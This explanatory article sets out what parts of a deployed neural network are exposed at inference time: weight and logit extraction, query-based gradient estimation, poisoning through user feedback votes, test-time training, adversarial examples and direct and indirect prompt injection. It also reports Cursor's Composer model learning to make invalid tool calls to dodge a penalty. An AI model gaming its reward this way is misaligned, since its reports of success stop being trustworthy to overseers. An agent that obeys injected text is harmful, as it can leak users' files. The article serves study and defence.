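# Which parts of a deployed neural network are exposed to attackers at inference time

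## The parts of a deployed neural network and the kinds of access to them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the many adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Developers find good values for the weights during training, using gradients (rates of change that indicate which way to adjust each weight), and then normally leave them fixed. Inference is running the trained network on an input to produce an output. A deployed network is one that people or programs use in this way, through a website or inside a phone or a car.

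The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. At the training stage, an attacker tampers with the data, the code or the weights. At the deployment stage, an attacker either feeds the trained network inputs that make it misbehave or extracts information that its operators meant to keep private. An attacker has more access to some parts of a deployed network than to others. The network has many parts besides its weights, and the easiest way to introduce them is to follow a single request.

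### One request through a hosted language model

A customer might type a question into an online shop's help chatbot. The shop wrote the chatbot, but the language model behind it (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) runs in the data centre of another company, the provider. The chatbot reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send inputs to a hosted model and receive its outputs.

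The question is often a small part of what the shop's program sends. The program puts a system prompt before it, in which the shop's developers describe in ordinary language what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The program may also include earlier messages, documents it has looked up, and the results of tools such as a web search. All of this makes up the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

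The provider's serving software then processes the request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source serving program, did this as of August 2025. The software checks the request, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler then picks requests for the next round of computation. It can join several into one long sequence, with a mask that stops each request from drawing on the others' tokens. On a public service, those requests may well come from different customers.

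The software then copies the token numbers from the server's ordinary memory to an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks and usually a graphics processor (GPU). The accelerator's memory already holds the weights, which the software loaded from a file at startup. The accelerator then runs a forward pass, in which each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, combines it with the layer's weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. A different question produces different activations but uses the same weights.

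Some of the intermediate results stay in memory longer. When a language model processes a token, it uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. The software stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of layers, and with long inputs it often takes up most of the GPU's memory (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026, *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*). It can also remain after the request ends. If a second request begins with the same text, the software can reuse the stored values, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026), a paper on keeping the cache on solid-state drives. This saving gives providers a strong reason to keep cached data from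 old requests.

The last layer turns activations into a prediction. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write this step as

probabilities = softmax(**W** · *g*)

where *g* is the hidden state, the list of activations that the earlier layers produce for the final position in the text, and **W** is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives the logits, one raw score per token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With only three tokens in the vocabulary and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real vocabularies are much larger. In Meta's first LLaMA models the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model, and the vocabulary has 32,000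 tokens.

The serving software then samples a token, in the simplest case by drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It turns the token back into text, adds it to the sequence and runs another forward pass over the new token alone, since the cache covers the rest. This repeats until the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches a length limit. The text travels back over an encrypted connection to the shop's program, which passes it to the customer.

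Where these parts are depends on the product. For a hosted model, the weights, activations and cache are on the provider's machines, while the shop owns the original system prompt. When a smart camera or phone runs its own model, all the parts are on a single device that the user owns.

### Reading, changing and inferring

A part of a deployed neural network can be "exposed" in three senses. An outsider may be able to read it directly, change it, or infer some or all of it from something else they can observe.

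Read and write access to the same part often differ. The customer in the example writes the question, and so fully controls that piece of the context. The customer can read the answer but can change it only indirectly, by asking something else. No API function lets a customer read the weights or overwrite them at will, but a customer may still infer some of them. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix **W** of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by sending ordinary API queries that cost less than $20. They recovered it up to a linear transformation, so the exact numbers remained partly undetermined. The matrix is a small share of a model's weights, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

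The exposure of logits depends on what the provider decides to return. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the full list. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for only the most likely tokens; *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives 20 tokens as the typical limit. Others return none. Google's Gemini models supplied log-probabilities up to version 2.5 Pro and stopped with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never supplied them, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). All of these models compute these values internally, so the provider chooses whether customers can read them and can reverse that choice with the next release.

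The system prompt is a borderline case between reading and inferring. The shop's customers can't see it directly, but some may get the model to repeat it. It seems best to count this as inference, since they see the model's version of the prompt, which may contain errors.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's access with three terms. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means the attacker has the weights and the architecture (the plan of the layers and their sizes), and so can compute anything the network can compute, including every activation and every gradient. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as black-box access plus the logits or the architecture.

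Sources define these kinds of access differently. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who has the weights but not the data is grey-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies the same terms to auditors. It defines white-box access as access to the weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to train the model further. Information about how developers built and deployed the system falls into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model. Such a company has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no more access to the weights than anyone else.

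For attacks at inference time, the narrow definition of white-box access is the most useful, because anyone with the weights and architecture can run the network privately and examine every step, even without the training data. The audit paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which a provider could grant to let an auditor run any computation on the weights without being able to copy them.

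The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" are also used loosely. Carlini and colleagues call their targets black-box models, although their attack relied on log-probabilities and on a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Under the stricter definition, that is grey-box access. To judge whether an attack applies to a particular service, one needs to know what its API accepts and returns, not just which label it has been given.

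### How far weights resemble a secret key

Cryptographers have sorted attacks by access for much longer. In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst sees only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has some of the original messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst picks messages and sees their encrypted versions. In all three, cryptographers assume that the analyst knows exactly how the cipher works and that only the key, a short number, is secret. This convention is known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

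Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, applied this picture to neural networks. The weights inside a network correspond to the key inside a cipher, the architecture to the public method, and queries to chosen plaintexts. They concluded that it would be very surprising if networks turned out to be safe, because cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while the designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and do not try to resist such attacks.

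The analogy is useful but inexact in several ways. One difference is that the method is often secret too. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report omits the model's architecture and size, so an attacker may start with less information than a cryptanalyst would.

The "key" is also much longer than a cipher's, and more than one version of it is correct. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) counts 64 bits for each parameter, or 64 × *m* bits for a network with *m* parameters. In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. Each of the *n* units allows one such rescaling, which leaves 64 × (*m* − *n*) bits to find. A toy network with 1,000 parameters and 50 units would still have 60,800 secret bits, compared with 128 for a common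 version of the AES cipher.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker must recover a network's actual parameters to succeed. A network with slightly wrong weights generally behaves almost like the original, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. Carlini and colleagues (2020) treat only the recovery of actual parameters as an interesting result. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that an approximate copy is often enough, for example for an attacker who wants similar accuracy or a surrogate model on which to prepare attacks against the real one. Their view fits commercial systems better, since a rival who wants a working product has little reason to care about small errors in the weights.

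Although neural networks are not designed to keep their weights secret, recovering the exact weights can be harder than recovering a cipher's key. Qaiss and colleagues simulated attacks that work out secrets from a chip's power consumption. With noise-free measurements, they needed recordings of fewer than ten computations to recover an AES key, but more than 150,000 to recover the weights of even simple networks. These attacks need varied data to distinguish candidate values for a secret, and a network's data, unlike a cipher's, become less varied from layer to layer. Rounding also makes candidates harder to distinguish, because different weights can produce the same rounded sum.

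### Who the attackers might be

The most ordinary attacker is a user with an account and some money to spend on queries. NIST calls this position "query access". Another attacker, who may have no account, puts text on a web page or in an email and waits for somebody's application to load it into the model's context. NIST calls this "resource control". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, counts access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as a form of access to the model. Altering a road sign in view of a car's camera would be an example.

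Other attackers neither read nor alter the victim's input or output. Another customer whose requests run on the same hardware can time their own requests and look for signs of other customers' activity. A network observer, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi point, can record the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. If the model runs on a camera or a drone, the device's owner can open it and attach measuring equipment. An intruder who breaks into the provider's servers or steals an employee's password may be able to copy or replace the weights.

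Finally, the provider operates the machines and, on an ordinary service, can read every prompt and answer. A customer with confidential data may therefore have to count the provider among the possible attackers, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does. Who counts as an outsider depends on whose secret is at stake, since the provider wants to keep the weights from its users and some users want to keep their prompts from the provider.

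The table takes the simplest of these positions, a user of a public API with no other foothold.

| Part | Can the user read it? | Can the user change it? | Can the user infer it from something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own text | Yes | Yes | No need |
| System prompt | No | No | Sometimes, from answers |
| Documents and tool results in the context | Only if the application displays them | Only with control of their source | Partly, from answers |
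| Output text | Yes | Only through the input and settings | No need |
| Logits | No, but some APIs return log-probabilities for the top tokens | Only through the input and settings | Sometimes, by combining many queries |
| Activations | No | Only through the input | Partly, where log-probabilities are available |
| KV cache | No | Only by adding entries through requests | Partly, from response times |
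| Weights | No | Only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Partly, from outputs |
| Serving software and accelerator | No | No | Partly, from response times |

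## Training with gradients and inference without them

Both training and inference run the forward pass. Training then measures the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it and adjusts the weights. Inference stops once the output is ready. A model used only for inference can still be attacked by its users, and a network with three weights is enough to show much of the reason.

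### One training step by hand

The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and produces one number, y:

h = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂)

y = 2h

Its weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 2. Suppose a developer trains it on the input (1, 2), for which the right answer, called the target, is 1. A training step has four parts:

1. The forward pass computes the output. The sum inside the brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h = 1 and y = 2.
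2. The loss is a single number that measures the error. This example uses half the squared error, ½ × (2 − 1)² = 0.5.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how fast the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. It works back from the output. The loss changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of output. The output is the last weight times h, and h is 1, so the rate for the last weight is 1 × 1 = 1. One layer further back, each unit of h changes the output by 2, and so changes the loss at a rate of 2. The first two weights multiply the inputs 1 and 2, so their rates are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. The full gradient is (2, 4, 1).
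4. The update moves each weight a little way against its rate. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the weights become 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 and 2 − 0.01 = 1.99.

For the same input, the network now outputs about 1.79, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.31. Developers repeat this step many times on different examples, usually averaging the gradient over a batch. Backpropagation makes this practical by reusing intermediate results. Here it computed the rate for h once and used it for both earlier weights.

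At inference, the service runs only the forward pass. It usually couldn't run the backward pass, because it has no correct answer to compare the output against. Inference also needs less memory. Training has to keep every layer's activations until backpropagation has used them, whereas inference can discard most of them once the next layer has finished, apart from the entries in the KV cache.

### The argument from forward-only inference

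The argument that this protects a deployed model has three premises:

1. The service computes no gradients.
2. Attackers need gradients.
3. Queries cannot change the weights.

If the first two are true, users can't work out how to fool or copy the model. If the third is true, they can't tamper with it either.

The first premise is true of most services, but it only covers what happens on the provider's machines. Researchers who study black-box attacks take it for granted. For example, *GenAttack* (2018), a paper on attacking image classifiers, assumes that the attacker cannot run backpropagation on the network. The rest of the argument therefore depends on whether attackers can find gradients some other way or do without them.

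### Estimating a gradient from queries

Suppose the three-weight network is behind an API that accepts any two numbers and returns y. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights can send three queries:

| Input | Output | Change in output ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | |
| (1.01, 2) | 2.01 | 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 |
| (1, 2.01) | 2.005 | 0.005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.5 |

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is therefore (1, 0.5). Backpropagation gives the same answer, since 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker knows that changing x₁ moves the output twice as much as changing x₂ by the same amount. Attackers use this kind of information to build adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer.

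This technique, called the method of finite differences, needs one query per input number plus one for the starting point. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of an image with 120,000 numbers, which requires 120,001 API calls, or 240,000 for a more accurate version of the method that steps in both directions. An attacker who alters the image gradually needs a new estimate for each change.

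Researchers soon found ways to use fewer queries. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes how the ZOO attack of 2017 estimates the gradient for only some of the pixels at each step. *Prior Convictions* (2018) found that a partial estimate can be enough, since getting only 20% of the gradient's coordinates right made a classifier mislabel more than 60% of images. A later attack, AutoZOOM, changes all the pixels at once in a random direction and measures the effect. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), this reduces the queries per step from twice the number of input values to two, without much loss of accuracy. GenAttack searches for a successful input without estimating gradients. Its developers report that an earlier black-box attack needed about 72 times as many queries against the same kind of target.

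Providers can make such estimates harder to obtain. If the API in the example rounded its answers to one decimal place, all three queries would return 2.0 and the estimated gradient would be zero. The attacker could take bigger steps, which would not reduce accuracy in this network as long as the sum inside the ReLU stayed positive. In a larger network, the rates of change vary with the input, so bigger steps give less accurate estimates. The 2019 paper on output randomization proposes adding random noise to the outputs, which hides small differences. An attacker can average the noise away by repeating queries, but has to pay for them. Returning only a label, such as "cat", is a stronger defense against this method, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label.

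Another reason finite differences work poorly on language models is that the inputs are tokens, and no token is 0.01 away from "shop". Carlini and colleagues (2024) list this, along with the limited precision of the outputs, among the reasons older extraction attacks don't scale to production language models.

### Using another model's gradients

An attacker who can't get useful gradients from the target can prepare the attack on a surrogate model. One way to make a surrogate is to send the target many inputs and train a new network on the labels it returns. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, so they can compute its gradients by backpropagation, build an input that fools it, and send that input to the target.

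An attack computed on a surrogate network often works on the target because networks trained on similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes, but it is not dependable. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the success rate may be low when the surrogate and the target are too different. Some attacks start from the surrogate's gradient and correct it by querying the target, which takes fewer queries than estimating the gradient from queries alone.

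Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run backpropagation on their own computer, even if every public service that hosts the model only runs forward passes.

The second premise is therefore false as stated, because some attackers need no gradients and others can estimate them or compute them on another model. Withholding gradients does make some attacks take more effort, and the extra effort depends heavily on how much detail the outputs contain.

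### What the queries leave undetermined

The three queries did not reveal the network's weights. A second network, with first-layer weights of 1 and 0.5 and an output weight of 1, computes y = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂). This is the same function the original network computes, by the rescaling rule for ReLU units described in the previous section, so an attacker cannot tell the two networks apart with any number of queries.

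For someone who only wants to manipulate inputs, the ambiguity makes no difference, and the second network would be a perfect surrogate for the first. It does matter for the gradient with respect to the weights, which is a different list of numbers from the gradient with respect to the input:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5, 0.25, 2 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Output at (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
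| Gradient of the output for the input | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Gradient of the loss for the weights | (2, 4, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Output at (1, 2) after one training step | 1.79 | 1.91 |

A developer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change the network while the example stays fixed. An attacker instead keeps the network fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the example. White-box access gives the attacker both gradients, but queries alone can give only the input gradient, because two networks that behave identically can have different weight gradients.

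The last row implies that a user who watched both networks go through the same training step could tell them apart afterwards. Fixed weights therefore hide some information that changing weights could reveal, which is a modest advantage of forward-only inference.

### Whether queries can change the weights

The third premise is the strongest of the three. On an ordinary service, answering a query does not change the model's weights. In several situations, however, a model appears to learn from its users, and in some of these, weights do change.

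| Situation | Do weights change? | Whose? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | No | | |
| Stored memory | No, only stored text | | |
| Conversations kept for training | Yes | A later version of the model, shared by its users | Hours or longer after the conversation |
| Test-time training | Yes, usually a small part | A temporary state for one request, document or session | While the model is in use, until a reset |
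| Fine-tuning service | Yes | The customer's own version | When the customer orders a training run |

#### Examples in the context

A language model can often solve a problem of an unfamiliar kind if the prompt contains a few solved examples. This is called in-context learning. The service only runs a forward pass, although the process looks like training.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out why the resemblance is so close. In a standard language model, an attention layer, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, passes its result to a small network that begins with a weight matrix *W*. Write *A* for the attention layer's result without the examples and *A* + *δ* for its result with them. The researchers proved that the examples have exactly the same effect on the output as leaving them out and adding this matrix to *W*:

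Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖²

Suppose an attention layer normally passes (1, 2) to the three-weight network, and some examples in the context change that to (1.4, 2). The sum inside the ReLU rises from 1 to 1.2. The formula gives a weight change of 0.2 × (1, 2) / 5 = (0.04, 0.08). Applying the altered weights, 0.54 and 0.33, to the original (1, 2) also gives 1.2.

The hardware never carries out this update, which is called "implicit" because it is a mathematical equivalent of the forward pass. The update is different for every token the model processes. The examples stop having an effect once they leave the context, and they don't affect other users' requests. Still, the result shows that fixed weights offer less protection than they seem to, since someone who controls the context can change a model's behaviour for that request as much as certain edits to its weights would.

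#### Stored memory

Chatbots that remember their users mostly do it by storing text. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, and a year later added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a newer version that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it later changes a note that the user will travel in July to say that the user went.

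The stored information reaches the model through the context. An OpenAI help page compares it to custom instructions and says that relevant details from earlier conversations "may be added to new ones". The weights aren't involved, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists memory and model training as separate settings. But with memory, something that enters a conversation today, including web page text the user didn't write, may influence the same user's answers weeks later.

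#### Conversations kept for training

Conversations can change a model's weights if the provider keeps the conversations and later trains on them. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

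OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and by default does not train on data from business accounts or its API. The API rule would normally cover the online shop's customers in the earlier example. However, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation.

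In 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for training on Claude users' data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as a new choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, with Anthropic now training on users' data unless they switch the setting off. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. These terms don't cover API or other commercial use.

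In all these cases, the conversation affects a later version of the model and leaves the version that answered unchanged. The later version can follow within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. For Cursor's earlier code-completion model, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours.

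Such feedback can change a model in ways nobody intended, even without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a faulty request to open a file, for example). Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

An attacker can exploit the same route. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who has no special access and can only write prompts and vote on answers. The user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. The study mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on them. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack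 and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

The attack was much weaker in open-ended answers. The false claim didn't take hold in them at that scale, and it appeared in only 16% even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were malicious. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers. With a second common training method, the multiple-choice effect shrank to 11%.

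The researchers trained these small models themselves, without whatever filters a commercial provider applies to its data. But a large provider's size may not protect it, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes and much less on their share of the total. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still picked a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any attack.

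#### Test-time training

Test-time training contradicts the first and third premises most directly, because the system updates its weights while answering. It makes up for the missing target by predicting each token in a document from the tokens before it and using the actual token as the target, so it can compute a loss on any text it reads.

The method of Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, reads a long text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch it takes the same kind of step as in the worked example:

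new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

As the model processes text, only one type of layer changes, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each block that changes also has an added fixed layer to protect what the model learned in its original training. Because the model stores earlier text in its weights, it doesn't have to look back over every earlier token, which made it 2.7 times faster than a standard model on texts of 128,000 tokens.

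That model was specially trained for this. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested a simpler version on existing open models, with one gradient step for every 128 tokens. Over the length of a book, prediction loss fell by 5 to 8% in three models with standard attention and by less than 1% in two models that use a different kind of attention in most layers. Processing took 34 to 49% longer. The models picked up a document's style and vocabulary but did not become better at answering questions about passages they no longer had access to. On this evidence, providers have little reason to add the technique to models that weren't built for it. That may change, because *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fit it to existing models without retraining them from scratch.

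In these systems, the changes are temporary. Saka's system, for instance, restores the original weights at the start of each document. The reset is partly a security measure, because without it one customer's text would alter the answers the next customer receives. Researchers often distinguish "fast" weights, which adapt to a particular text, from "slow" weights, which stay as training left them, as *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) does.

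Weights can also change without backpropagation. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a fixed formula to compute the fast weights from stored activations before the model begins its answer. A service could therefore satisfy the first premise but violate the third.

Temporary updates to a model can still do harm. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared chat sessions with identical hostile queries and found that attacks succeeded 13 percentage points more often, on average, when the model updated itself between turns. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that updates can weaken a model's safety training even when the system discards them after every answer.

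#### Fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples. The customer uploads the data, and the provider runs the training and stores the result as a separate version or a small add-on, leaving the base model and other customers' versions unchanged. The provider computes the gradients, so the customer can change the weights without seeing them. This kind of service is open to attacks that an inference-only API is not, even when the same company runs both on the same base model.

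## Inputs that an attacker can write

Every user of a deployed model can write its input, and strangers can often write part of it by altering a road sign or sending an email that the model processes. Few people can change the model's weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The attack doesn't change the weights, so guarding them doesn't prevent it.

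### Why small changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make image classifiers fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that even a purely linear model has this weakness if it has enough inputs.

Suppose a classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. The weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers with an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

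To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 on average, so all 10,000 changes together lower it by 2. An image that scored 1 now scores −1. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, its confidence in "cat" drops from 73% to 27%.

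For a linear model with *n* inputs and a limit of *ε* on each change, the largest possible effect on the score is

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|)

which grows with the number of inputs, even though no single pixel changes by more than *ε*. Random noise of the same size does much less. Its effects mostly cancel, and in this example they would typically add up to about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. Knowing the right direction for each pixel therefore makes the attack about 100 times as strong, which is why a classifier can cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attacker.

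A deep network built from ReLU units is nonlinear overall but linear within small regions, and its gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error the most. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step in that direction. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time, because the best direction changes as the image does.

### What attackers can do with different access

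An attacker with the model's weights can use one round of backpropagation to find which way to change every pixel. They can also test as many altered images as they like in private, so the target's operator sees only the final one.

An attacker who can see scores but not weights has to estimate the direction from queries, as the previous section explained. If the attacker sees only labels, small changes to the input usually don't change the output. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, avoids this problem by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It moves that image towards the one the attacker wants to use and keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong. On full-size photographs this could take hundreds of thousands of queries.

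Attacks that use a surrogate model can take far fewer queries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained surrogates using only the labels that commercial services returned. After 6,400 queries to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, the real model misclassified 84% of the images they had prepared on the surrogate. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries each were enough for success rates of 96% and 89%. The targets were classifiers of handwritten digits, and the changes to the images were much larger than 0.02 per pixel, so these rates are little evidence of how today's systems would fare. The attacks did show that hiding both the weights and the scores is not enough to stop evasion.

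### How robust image classifiers have become

The most studied defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as a problem with two nested parts:

minimize over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over allowed changes *δ*: loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

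The inner part finds the change *δ* to image *x* that most increases the loss, given the correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Training takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run an attack for every training example.

Robustness proved difficult to measure, because a defense can look strong when the attack used to test it is weak. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three that use the model's gradients and one that uses only its output scores. They applied it to more than 50 defended models and found that published robustness figures were often more than ten percentage points too high.

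*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. In the second row of the table, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), and in the other rows it applies to the change to each pixel.

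| Images and allowed change | Models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against an ordinary model, no attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

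The last column covers only the models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. The averages also include some weak models, because the leaderboard goes back to 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first row gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.3% of attacked ones. This is real progress, since an ordinary model gets almost none of the attacked images right. But the robust model gets 6.4% of unattacked images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel suggests that an organization may accept losing two points of accuracy in return for protection, but that losing ten may make the model unusable.

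Even these figures hold only for the kind of change tested. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail against a rotation or a sticker. *Auto-ART* reports a benchmark of nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models, in which accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It can guarantee that no change under a certain size will alter the answer, but only for one way of measuring size.

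### Instructions and data in one sequence

An attacker can target a language model by writing instructions in its input, which is simpler than making small numerical changes and, unlike them, is possible with words. Developers want the model to give the most authority to the system prompt, then to the user's message, then to any documents or tool results. All of these share one sequence of tokens, and Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces the ranking. Models learn to follow it in training, and usually do, but they can still treat a sentence in a web page as a command.

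An attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection, and it has two distinct forms. In a direct injection, a user overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a customer of the online shop might persuade its chatbot to promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. The shop is the victim, and the attacker can read each answer and try again.

In an indirect injection, a third party hijacks someone else's session. The attacker might put an instruction in a product review, which a chatbot reads when a customer asks about the product. The customer may never find out. One text can also reach many victims. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report published with the model in September 2026) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, where it could compromise every assistant that summarizes it.

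The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its user. An agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, can also send private files to a stranger or change code. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract sensitive information by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers.

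### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement of these attacks. The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week competition together with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent worked on a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it.

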